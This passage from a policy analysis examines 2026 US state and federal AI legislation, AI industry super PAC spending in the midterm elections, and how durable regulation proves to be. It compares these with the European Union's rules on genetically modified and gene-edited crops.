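The pattern looks different outside the legislatures. In 2026 the Trump administration asked companies for early access to their models, and Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalize this approach. They also report that a White House task force on superintelligence has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The administration, which had opposed regulation, has thus adopted the requirement that Wiener had to drop from SB 53.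 Bullock dates the White House's shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defense. The administration may have responded more to alarming evidence than to campaigners.

Blocking bills in Congress has been easier than passing them. A bill has to get through committees, both houses and the president's desk, and opponents need to stop it at only one of those stages. Skeptics of regulation have blocked safety rules this way, and defenders of state laws have blocked federal preemption of those laws.

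The resulting deadlock favors the risk-focused camp, because states can legislate while Congress does nothing. When preemption fails, California's law stays in place and other states can copy it. The risk-focused camp also keeps what it already has if a federal safety bill fails, though it loses a chance to go further. This helps explain why accelerationists, who usually want fewer federal laws, need one that preempts state laws.

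Bills have been easier to enact in the states. Two of the three state bills in the table became law. One party controlled the government in both California and New York, so the main obstacle in each state was the governor, and amendments could satisfy governors.

### Whether strict states are pulling others upward

American states had little room to restrict genetically modified crops, but several have now acted on AI. This raises the question of whether AI rules in the United States have begun to ratchet up as European crop rules did.

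The sponsors of the federal FRONTIER Act took California's law as their model for defining catastrophic risk, though they did not make the federal rule stricter on this point. California's definition covers more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the June draft of the federal bill did not require the harm to come from a single incident, although the state laws do. Within seven weeks the sponsors had moved to the states' version. The first FRONTIER Act, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (*The FRONTIER Act*, 2026), used nearly the same words as California's law.

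Preemption proposals have also become more favorable to the states. The 2025 proposal would have banned state AI rules for ten years without setting federal ones. The three proposals in December 2026 would all let states go further than the federal rules.

State rules may also spread more easily for AI than they did for food. A food company could sell labeled products in one state and unlabeled ones in the next, but an AI developer usually offers the same model across the country, and anyone in Texas can read a safety framework it publishes for California. One large state may therefore be enough to set a national minimum for disclosure.

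New York is the best evidence that states were converging on a common standard rather than competing to be stricter. Its bill started out tougher, but rather than pulling California up, New York moved down to California's level on the most important provisions and went beyond it on a few, such as the deadline for reporting incidents. Companies that wanted uniform rules got most of them without help from Congress.

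The last step in Bernauer's process is also missing, because no federal law has adopted the states' rules. A federal law could be weaker than the state rules that prompted it, as happened with genetically modified food, Bernauer's own subject. Vermont passed a mandatory labeling law in 2014, and it took effect in July 2016. Several large food companies responded by announcing labels for the whole country, as his theory would predict. Later that month Congress overrode Vermont's law with a national disclosure law that let companies use a scannable code in place of words on the package.

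The first FRONTIER Act could have had a similar effect by barring states from requiring more disclosure than federal rules did. Whether US rules ratchet up or repeat the Vermont outcome depends mainly on whether the next federal law sets a minimum or a maximum for the states. Unlike a strict EU country, which can vote against a maximum in EU law, California's government has no vote on one set by Congress.

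Even if a strict federal law passes in 2027, state laws may not be the main cause. The Mythos announcement and the Democratic victory both came after California acted, and either could have changed what Congress was willing to consider.

### Institutions and lobbying as a rival explanation

Institutions and corporate interests can explain much of this record without polarization. California offers something close to a controlled comparison. The same senator sponsored a bill that failed in 2024 and another that passed in 2025, both under the same Democratic governor and a Democratic legislature, so party conflict cannot explain the different outcomes. The second bill cost companies much less, and Anthropic endorsed it. Jacobson and colleagues would describe this as a move from hard toward soft governance, which attracts less resistance even when one party holds all the power.

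In Europe, too, the most effective opponents of binding rules were governments with national companies to protect, and they came from different political families. Most of the left and most of the right voted the same way in the final vote in Parliament.

A company's commercial interests can also predict its behavior better than its camp does. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic, a funder of the risk-focused campaigns, had been circulating among legislators. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. A defender could answer that a modest bill with a chance of passing is worth more than a strict one with no chance. Hashim replies that a weak law could use up Congress's willingness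 to act and prevent a stronger one.

The ban on state AI laws failed because Republicans disagreed among themselves. Governors defended their own powers, and populists and child safety advocates distrusted the technology companies. Lobbying is a poor explanation for the 99–1 vote against the ban, since some of the richest technology companies wanted it and Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress. If the issue had already divided the parties as sharply as taxes do, Republican leaders might have held their members together and passed the ban. Weak party polarization helped the risk-focused camp in that contest.

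The failed bargain of 2026 is the most likely place to find an effect of polarization between the camps. Obernolte and Trahan offered each side something it said it wanted, federal safety rules for one and fewer state laws for the other. Many Democrats refused to consider the bill even after its preemption clause was narrowed, while Thierer ruled out any deal without such a clause. These refusals could mean that the clause had become a test of loyalty, or that people expected better terms later. Democrats had good reason to wait, since they were likely to win Congress in November. By December, Trahan had removed the clause they objected to.

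## Campaign money and the 2026 elections

While Congress argued over federal AI rules, both camps were spending heavily on the elections that would decide who wrote the next bill. They borrowed their method from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 its super PAC, Fairshake, used a very large fund to attack candidates who wanted strict crypto rules and to support potential allies in both parties. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that the AI groups followed this model. It can change policy in three ways:

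1. Reward. Money helps a friendly candidate win, and a winner who hopes for more help next time has a reason to listen to the donor.
2. Punishment. Attack advertisements can end the career of a legislator who wrote an unwelcome bill.
3. Deterrence. Other legislators notice the attack and decide not to write such a bill themselves.

Deterrence may be the cheapest way to influence legislators, since one expensive defeat can affect hundreds of them. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, on the messages the two main AI political networks were sending. Leading the Future was warning politicians that they would become targets if they pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input, while Public First was telling those politicians that they could count on its support.

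### The networks and their money

| Group | Main donors | Aim in the elections |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million), the investor Ron Conway | Elect supporters of light regulation and preemption |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to its nonprofit arm), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei ($1 million), Anthropic researchers | Elect supporters of binding rules in both parties |
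| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees, teachers' and professors' unions | Make AI industry money a liability for candidates |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | Defeat candidates close to the AI industry |

The two largest networks each have separate arms for the two parties. Leading the Future uses Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, while Public First uses Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Anthropic stipulated that its gift could not be used on elections, according to Sledge. Such a condition has limited effect, because a nonprofit can spend the restricted gift on its other work and free up other money for campaigns.

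AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million as of November 6, according to Gage. The accelerationist side spent $27.9 million, while Public First, its allies and the groups campaigning against AI money spent $44.4 million. The figures come from Transformer's *AI Policy FEC Tracker*, which collects Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings every six hours for a chosen list of committees.

The accelerationist figure is probably too low. Hashim and Irwin (2026) counted $28.4 million for Leading the Future and its affiliates in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, three weeks before the tracker showed $27.9 million. Gage also notes that filings put the network's support for one Senate candidate at $3.2 million, while press reports put it at $4.8 million. The writer Molly White, who runs a separate tracker, counted $79 million in total across 68 House and Senate races.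 Committees had to file their post-election reports by December 3, and those reports could change all these totals.

None of the trackers covers everything the groups raised. In April, Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Three months later, FEC data compiled by Citation Needed showed only $75.8 million for its three super PACs. Part of the difference may be money held by its nonprofit arm, which does not have to name its donors. The recipients can also be hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules.

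### The race against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's efforts to punish candidates focused mainly on Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act. He ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. The two main networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, according to Sledge. Rogelberg includes allied groups and counts $27 million, with $19 million for Bores and $8 million against. Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who received 39 percent of the vote.

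The result is weak evidence that attack advertisements work. Lasher was already the favorite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York. Bores also had $19 million in AI money behind him, about twice the total spent against him, so Leading the Future's $8 million is not an obvious explanation for his defeat. Even during the campaign, the networks disagreed about the effect of their advertisements. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that each network gave the publication a poll, and only Public First's had Bores ahead.

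Bores's defeat did little to advance the accelerationists' policy goals. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from them, and he promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores. He later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future did keep an experienced author of AI laws out of Congress, which may matter because few legislators know the subject well enough to write a detailed bill.

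Bores said on election night that the race had not set the example his opponents intended, and he later told Sledge that the spending had raised the profile of AI. The Information called the result a Pyrrhic victory for Leading the Future. Kovacevich thought Public First had failed too, because it wanted to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation. In July Leading the Future was still talking about building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions," according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

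### Whether the threat worked

Candidates spoke out more about AI after the attack on Bores, which suggests that it did not frighten other politicians. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democratic campaigns or their allies advertised on holding technology companies to account. From 2020 to 2024, it found only two such advertisements that mentioned Big Tech. Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry and has a reason to stress the trend, but the increase is too large to be explained by how the group defines such advertisements. One of the new advertisements attacked Laurie Buckhout, a Republican in North Carolina, because an AI super PAC supported her.

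The threat also helped the other side raise money. A week after the primary, Public First's nonprofit arm announced it had raised $20 million in ten days. Its organizers credited a backlash against attacks on candidates who favored regulation, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). In Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026), Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, said he began donating because he feared a rich and ruthless group would silence politicians.

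Leading the Future became more cautious. It reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026 and spent most of its fall money on races that were not competitive. Shortly before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. The network also backed Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, so its support was not limited to opponents of regulation.

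Support for safe candidates can still buy goodwill, and it produces an impressive record. Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. By White's count in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, so its high overall rate came mostly from choosing safe races.

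These results don't rule out deterrence. A legislator who quietly drops a bill leaves no record, and the candidates who advertised on AI were mostly Democrats in a year when attacking technology companies looked popular. State legislators in quieter years may be easier to frighten. But the threat from the industry's super PACs depends on their reputation for winning, and Hashim expects members of Congress to fear them less after November.

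### What happened in November

Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive general election race. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The network also backed Buckhout and Montana's Aaron Flint, who both lost. It supported one notable winner, Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat whose Republican opponent Public First supported.

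The table counts the candidates Gage names in describing the two networks' most important general election results. It leaves out most safe seats.

| Network | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. A candidate's party therefore predicted the result much better than which network supported the candidate. The one Republican winner was Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska senator who also had crypto money behind him.

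Every candidate opposed by the groups that tried to make AI money a liability lost. Tomorrow Together opposed six candidates and Guardrails Alliance opposed five. Both opposed Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, so there were ten candidates in all. Nine were Republicans, and party may explain their losses, since Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that year. The loss of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, is harder to explain that way because he was a Democrat. Guardrails Alliance may have contributed to his defeat, but he may also have been in trouble before the group chose to oppose him.

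Voters also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and 40 went against the industry. Gage counts measures in ten states, with almost twenty in Ohio. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that the city of Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its charter, while voters in Perry, Ohio, put financial and operating conditions on companies that seek tax breaks.

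These measures are better evidence about opinion than the congressional races because voters were voting on a policy rather than a candidate. But the towns that voted on them aren't a random sample, because a measure is more likely to reach the ballot where opponents of data centers are organized. A vote against a local data center is also different from a vote for safety tests on frontier models. Still, the measures had an immediate effect on policy, unlike most of the super PAC spending. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term halts could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in US data center capacity.

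### Money, party or issue

In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers were a major or crucial influence on their choice. Other polls found that few people consider AI the top issue. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that when a New York Times/Siena poll let people name any issue, fewer than 0.5 percent chose AI or data centers as the most important to their vote. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 percent called AI the country's most important problem.

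Much of the difference comes from the questions asked. A voter can call several issues "major" but can name only one as the most important. In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note that more people in the poll with the 56 percent result cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. Data centers can also matter through those other issues. A voter angry about electricity bills may blame a data center and still tell a pollster that prices are the main problem.

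Analysts who read the election differently may therefore disagree less than they seem to. According to the summary of *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), anger over data centers helped Democrats win. Hashim concludes that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. An issue can add to a party's margin in many districts without changing the winner in most of them.

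Newsweek linked AI to defeat more directly, finding that 13 (87 percent) of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were AI "boosters" on its scorecard. But it does not give the share of boosters among Republicans who survived in similar districts. If that share was also about 87 percent, a member's record on AI made no difference.

Newsweek reports that Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centers, while Tech Oversight cites an estimate of about $60 million for a differently defined group of advertisements on technology and AI. Campaigns usually test messages before paying to broadcast them, so this spending is good evidence that strategists expected the subject to help. Many voters therefore also saw messages about AI that were unconnected to the AI super PACs.

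An experiment could separate the three causes. A network would randomly assign similar Republican-held districts to three groups. It would spend nothing in the first, pay for advertisements about health costs in the second, and spend the same amount on advertisements about data centers in the third.

| Group of districts (invented results) | Change in Republican vote share since 2024 |
|---|---|
| No spending by the network | −6 points |
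| Advertisements about health costs | −7 points |
| Advertisements about data centers | −9 points |

In this example, the national swing against Republicans accounts for 6 points. Spending on an ordinary subject adds 1 point, and choosing data centers as the subject adds 2 more. All the targeted candidates might lose, but most would have lost even without the network's spending.

There are too few competitive House districts for a precise experiment, and no super PAC wants to stay out of a promising race for the sake of research. Randomizing across advertising markets is more practical. In 2006, Governor Rick Perry's campaign in Texas let political scientists randomize when and where some of its television advertisements ran. The advertisements moved opinion strongly, but the effect faded within about a week.

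Researchers who have only the 2026 results could compare each targeted candidate with a similar candidate from the same party whom the networks ignored. This would remove much of the effect of the Democratic wave. Some selection bias would remain, because the networks had private polls and could choose to oppose candidates who were weaker than they looked.

The effect of AI money on legislation has to be measured separately from its effect on elections. Researchers would need to compare the 2027 votes of members of Congress who had AI money behind them with the votes of members who did not, after matching them by party, district and earlier views. To look for deterrence, they could check whether state legislators, especially those planning to run for Congress, introduced fewer AI bills after the attack on Bores.

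### An industry that pays for both sides

The AI industry was divided before the elections began, unlike the American companies that defended modified crops. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future exists largely because Anthropic supported state AI laws. White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the political fight mirrors the commercial competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta and Google spend separately on politics, so the industry doesn't divide neatly into two sides.

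OpenAI is also divided. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt among the company's employees, some of whom gave money to the other side. Seed companies faced no comparable revolt from their own scientists in the 1990s. The investor Conway regretted donating at all, according to an aide, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

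In Europe, the food industry split because supermarkets could drop genetically modified ingredients at little cost. Anthropic cannot drop AI, and the rules it supports would apply to its own products. It may sincerely want protection from a dangerous race, or it may expect to cope with regulation better than its rivals. Whatever its motive, legislators can cite the support of a large AI company when opponents say that regulation would destroy the industry.

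The division between the two camps has limits. Anthropic is still developing frontier models, so it is unlikely to fund efforts to halt development completely. Guardrails Alliance depends less on any one developer, but it also raises money from people who work in the industry.

### Whether the safety network can still work with both parties

Public First supported Republicans because Senate Democrats, even with a large majority, will need several Republican votes to pass most bills. Having supporters in both parties could also keep voters from treating AI safety as a Democratic cause.

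Most of the Republicans the network supported in notable races lost. This is poor evidence that their views on AI hurt them, because Leading the Future's Republicans lost too. But the losses directly damage the network's strategy, since candidates who lost cannot sponsor or vote for a bill. Ricketts is the only Republican winner Gage names for the network, and one senator cannot pass a bill alone.

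The strategy also faces opposition from groups that want many of the same restrictions. Shaunna Thomas, who runs Guardrails Alliance, says Republican leaders are on the wrong side of public opinion and that Democrats should boldly take advantage of this. That may help Democrats win elections, but it encourages Republicans to see AI regulation as the other party's cause. Some Democrats also warn that Guardrails' attacks on members of their own party could help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI.

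President Trump's allies have begun attacking Anthropic and safety advocates, which makes support from Public First riskier for a Republican. Hashim and Irwin expect Leading the Future to become more partisan by 2028. If each network ends up spending mainly on one party, their money could deepen the party division over AI, which has so far been weak among voters.

This has not happened yet. During the campaign, a super PAC that Trump backs attacked Democrats over their ties to data centers, and Florida's Republican attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. Republicans evidently see some advantage in opposing parts of the AI industry. Public First's leader, Brad Carson, said after the election that the network had shown its might, and it plans to continue. The network still intends to pursue its two-party strategy, but that now depends more on persuading Republicans already in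 Congress than on electing new ones.

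## How long the winning rules last

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI lasted fifteen months, but Europe adopted a special law for engineered crops in 1990 and still applies the same approach to most of them. The European law is an example of lock-in, in which a rule survives because changing it would now take a lot of money or effort, or because someone can block the change, even if the original reasons for the rule have weakened.

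### What holds a rule in place

Four things tend to make a rule durable:

1. Blocking power. If a third of the votes can stop a new law, a third can also preserve an old one after the majority has changed its mind.
2. Investment. People spend money on the assumption that a rule will stay. American farmers bought modified seed and the herbicides to go with it, while European supermarkets arranged supplies of unmodified ingredients.
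3. Beneficiaries. A rule can bring some people work, income or protection from competitors, and they have a reason to defend it. A law that requires AI audits would create a profession of AI auditors.
4. Attitudes. A rule can influence how people see its subject. Ely, Friedrich and colleagues (2022), in *Governing Agricultural Biotechnologies in the United States, the United Kingdom, and Germany*, argue that the EU's 1990 directive presented engineered organisms as unknown and risky, which limited how Europeans could debate later techniques.

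The fourth effect is the hardest to prove. Many Europeans were worried about genetic engineering by 1995, but the directive may have caused little of that worry, since most people had probably never heard of it.

The legal form of a measure also matters, because it determines who can undo it.

| Form | What it takes to undo it | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A new law, which in the United States usually needs 60 Senate votes and the president's signature | The EU's AI Act, which the EU amended within two years |
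| Executive order | The signature of the current president | Biden's 2023 order, which Donald Trump revoked |
| Agency practice | New instructions from the agency's leaders, unless a statute requires the practice | The AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed and redirected |
| Company promise | A decision by the company | Anthropic's commitment to pause, which it dropped in 2026 |

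Formal agency regulations are harder to change than ordinary practice, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider comments first. But courts can strike them down. In 2020 the US Department of Agriculture issued a regulation that exempted some gene-edited plants from its rules. A federal judge threw out the whole regulation in December 2024, and the older rules returned.

Legal form only partly explains how long a rule lasts. Europe's halt on approving genetically modified crops lasted about six years, even though it had no basis in law. It survived because European law prohibited the sale of a modified crop until officials approved it, so governments that wanted to keep these crops out only had to prevent a decision.

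### The crop dispute after 2003

The halt ended in May 2004, a year after the United States complained to the WTO. National ministers could not agree on Bt-11, an insect-resistant sweet maize, so the European Commission approved imports of the maize without them. In 1998 the Commission had been afraid to use that power against Austria and Luxembourg. By 2004 it could point to new rules on labeling and tracing, which had just taken effect.

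The trade panel reported in September 2006. According to the WTO (2006), the EU had denied halting approvals, but the panel found a halt that ran from at least June 1999 to August 2003. InforMEA adds that the panel blamed five member governments, the Commission or both for preventing approvals. The panel found undue delay in the approval procedures for 24 of the 27 products the complaining countries listed. It also found that national bans on approved crops broke trade rules because governments had not based them on proper risk assessments. It rejected the other claims.

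The United States gained little from this victory. The EU had to finish its procedures without undue delay, but according to Telos' *GMO's, WTO and the EU*, it did not have to approve the crops. IISD reports that the panel made no recommendation about the general halt, because the approval of Bt-11 had already ended it. Canada and Argentina later settled with the EU, and the United States never imposed trade penalties over the case. The EU kept its approval system, and Dorn (2011) calls the result a win-win for the EU, though that overlooks the finding against the national bans.

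Foreign pressure has little effect on such rules. *Confounding Conventional Wisdom* argues that trade barriers based on health or environmental protection are especially hard to remove because people see them as relevant to every citizen. Relaxing a food safety rule under American pressure can anger anyone who buys food, while cutting a steel tariff mainly angers steelmakers.

After 2004 the Commission approved many modified crops for import, mostly as animal feed, which European livestock farmers needed, but hardly anyone in Europe grew them. In 2013 American farmers planted more than 70 million hectares of modified crops, as Kenneally and O'Farrell report, while European farmers planted roughly 100,000. When national governments voted on new crops, they rarely reached the required majority either for or against.

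In 2015 the EU tried to end this deadlock by letting each country ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, such as land use, farm policy or economic effects. Seventeen countries and four regions soon did so. The trade panel had faulted earlier bans for lacking adequate evidence of danger, which the 2015 law no longer required. The change made national bans more secure, but it also let countries that wanted the crops grow them without persuading their neighbors to do the same.

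### How gene editing reopened the law

Most modified crops on the market are transgenic, meaning they contain genes from a species they could not breed with. Gene editing can instead change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point. It became much cheaper and easier after 2012, when researchers developed a tool called CRISPR.

Companies hoped that the EU directive's exemption for mutagenesis, the older method of causing random mutations, would also cover precise edits. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001, when the EU last rewrote the directive. A plant with a single deliberate change therefore needed the full authorization that plants with many random mutations did not.

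The decision extended the old law to a technique lawmakers had not considered, but it gave plant breeders a strong reason to seek a new law. National governments asked the Commission for a study in 2019, and in 2021 the Commission concluded that the law was unfit for some edited plants, partly because its requirements could be out of proportion to the risk. The law was also hard to enforce. Laboratories cannot always distinguish an edited plant from one that mutated naturally, so inspectors may be unable to tell which rules apply. The Commission proposed a separate law in 2023, according to the IP Helpdesk's *Council Adopts Regulation on New Genomic Techniques* (2026).

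Opponents came close to blocking it. On April 21, 2026, Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia voted against it in the Council of the European Union, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained. A law of this kind must be supported by at least 55 percent of member countries with at least 65 percent of the EU's population, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. According to Inf'OGM's *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs/NGTs*, the 18 supporting countries had 66.59 percent of the population. That was 1.59 points above the threshold, or about seven million people, so the proposal would have failed if one supporting country the size of Portugal had abstained.

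Austria, which had banned an approved maize in 1997, opposed the 2026 law. But the five governments that had promised in 1999 to block new approvals (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) all voted for it. All five had used the 2015 law to ban cultivation of modified crops. The new law left those bans in place, so the governments could support gene editing without reversing their earlier decision.

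The European Parliament approved the text without amendments on June 17. The European Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* says that the regulation entered into force on July 16 but will not apply until July 17, 2028, because officials first have to write detailed procedures and guidance.

### The two categories

The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers two techniques. Targeted mutagenesis changes a plant's DNA at chosen points, and cisgenesis inserts DNA from plants that breeders could already cross with it. Edited plants belong to category 1 if nature or conventional breeding could also have produced them. To qualify, a plant has to stay within several limits:

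- Targeted mutagenesis may replace or insert up to 20 nucleotides, the single letters of DNA, at each point. It may delete any number. No stretch of DNA that codes for a protein may contain more than three such changes.
- Cisgenesis may insert longer sequences, but they must come from the breeders' gene pool. They may not interrupt one of the plant's own genes unless the resulting combination already occurs in that pool.
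- The total may not exceed 20 changes for each copy of the plant's basic set of chromosomes. A tomato, which has two copies, could have up to 40 changes, and bread wheat, which has six, could have up to 120.

All other edited plants covered by the regulation belong to category 2. Transgenic plants remain under the older law.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Transgenic plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Officials check that the plant meets the limits | Risk assessment adapted to the plant, then authorization | Full risk assessment and authorization |
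| Labels | Seeds only | Seeds and products | Seeds and products |
| National cultivation bans | Not allowed under the rules for modified crops | Allowed | Allowed |
| Organic farming | Prohibited for now | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A plant also cannot enter category 1 if its developer meant it to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide. Parliament asked for this exclusion, according to EUbusiness' *EU final go-ahead to new GMO techniques for plants*. Farmers spray herbicide-tolerant crops with the matching weedkiller, which can produce resistant weeds and lead to heavier spraying. Insecticidal plants can harm pollinators and other useful insects along with pests. Both kinds of plant can still reach the market through category 2, where officials can assess and monitor them.

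The lighter category excludes herbicide tolerance and one form of insect resistance, the two traits that made the first generation of modified crops controversial. Ely and colleagues cite a 2016 estimate that these traits accounted for 99 percent of the area planted with modified crops. Excluding them was politically important because supporters could then present edited plants as something different.

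The EU's gene editing law only partly judges plants by their properties, although AgNavigator's *EU embraces 'product-based' gene editing rules* describes it as a decisive move toward doing so. A developer of an edited plant must prove that it belongs in category 1, while a conventional breeder with an identical plant does not have to. According to the regulation, herbicide-tolerant crops can cause problems "regardless of the breeding technique," yet it adds no such checks for conventionally bred ones.

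Opponents object most to the loss of information. Friends of the Earth Europe's *EU vote on new GMOs* says that more than 350 food companies asked lawmakers to keep clear labels. Austria argued that dropping risk assessments for category 1 violated the precautionary principle, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts text governing use of new genomic techniques*. Defenders can answer that a risk assessment makes little sense for a plant that could have arisen in an ordinary field. But without labels on food, consumers who object to the technique itself can avoid it only by buying organic products.

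The new law may itself become hard to reverse. Once breeders have sold category 1 seeds for several years, farmers will have invested in them, and plants descended from the seeds through ordinary breeding will need no further check. The Commission must report on the law within seven years of the first decision under it and fully evaluate it two to three years after that report, by which time the seeds could be widespread.

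### Bernauer's prediction

In 2003 Bernauer expected Europe and the United States to stay on their separate courses "for the next few years," because he thought the forces that had driven them apart would keep them apart.

Bernauer's prediction that strict rules would last held for much longer than he claimed it would. Europe took 23 years to make its first large exception, and even then it kept the old law for transgenic crops. Bernauer had expected growing opposition among European farmers to help keep the rules strict, but by 2026 Copa and Cogeca, which represent farmers and their cooperatives, supported gene editing, hoping for crops that could cope with drought and disease.

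Bernauer also said that pressure on Europe would grow if most other countries moved toward the American model. Several did so for gene editing, including Brazil and some Asian countries. His forecast for the trade dispute was less accurate. He expected the WTO to uphold Europe's strict rules, but the panel found several violations. He was right, however, that a legal challenge would not open the European market.

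England offers a rough test of how much the EU's voting rules delayed the change. In 2023, after Britain had left the EU, Parliament passed a law easing the rules for gene-edited plants in England, without needing Austria's or Germany's agreement. The EU acted three years later. However, the British government also wanted to show that leaving the EU had benefits, so it might have moved faster than other governments under any voting rules.

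American policy has changed less. In 2016 Congress passed a law that required companies to disclose engineered ingredients and overrode Vermont's stricter law. Kenneally and O'Farrell see this as a step toward Europe, which had required labels for years. They see Europe's plan to deregulate some edited crops as a step toward the United States. Both steps were real, but the American law did not change how agencies approve crops. More than 90 percent of American corn, cotton and soybeans came from engineered seed in 2025. The two sides are converging on new techniques but remain far apart on the crops that started the dispute.

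### AI measures that did not last

Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Congress had no part in either decision. Companies had not built much around the reporting requirement, so few people lost anything when it ended.

The AI Safety Institute, which Biden's Commerce Department created to test advanced models, survived in a different form. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, study foreign AI systems, and resist burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. When the administration asked developers for early access to their models in 2026, it probably helped that the government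 already employed people who knew how to test them.

Europe's AI Act was a statute with broad support, but the EU weakened part of it before that part took effect. The law's duties for high-risk uses, such as software for hiring or policing, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027, and delayed the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to August 2, 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

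The EU passed this amendment within about eight months of the Commission's proposal, while the gene-editing law took almost three years. A law may be easiest to change before it applies, because few people have yet invested in it or benefited from it. The amendment also postponed rules rather than repealing them. It added a ban on AI apps that create fake nude images of people, and it did not cancel the duties on general-purpose models that Parliament had fought for in 2023.

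A company's promises depend on its own judgment of its interests. In 2023 Anthropic said it would pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that a careful company that stopped alone would leave AI development to less careful ones. If keeping a promise puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, the promise can last only if a rule also binds its rivals.

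California's SB 53 solves part of this problem by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which makes their promises easier to enforce. But a company can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change.

### Whether regulators can afford to wait

These examples concern rules that governments or companies had already adopted. A regulator may also lose the chance to adopt a rule at all. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a race between policymakers who are learning about a technology and an industry that is gaining political power. The argument rests on three main assumptions:

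1. Policymakers do not know at first which rules would be best.
2. They learn mostly by watching people use the technology, so they learn faster when the industry grows faster.
3. Growth also gives the industry political power, which it uses to prevent unwelcome rules.

If these assumptions hold, a policymaker who waits for good evidence may find that the industry has become too strong to regulate. Slowing the industry doesn't solve this, because it also slows learning.

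An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose a technology turns out to be harmful. The second column gives the chance that the regulator has recognized the harm by a given year, and the third gives the chance that the regulator can still pass a rule. If the two are independent, their product is the chance of an informed rule in that year.

| Year | Recognizes the harm | Can still act | Can pass an informed rule |
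|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| 4 | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| 6 | 60% | 45% | 27% |
| 8 | 80% | 20% | 16% |

Here the regulator does best by acting around year 4, when it probably still doesn't know about the harm. If it waits until year 8, it will know twice as much but have little power to act on what it knows.

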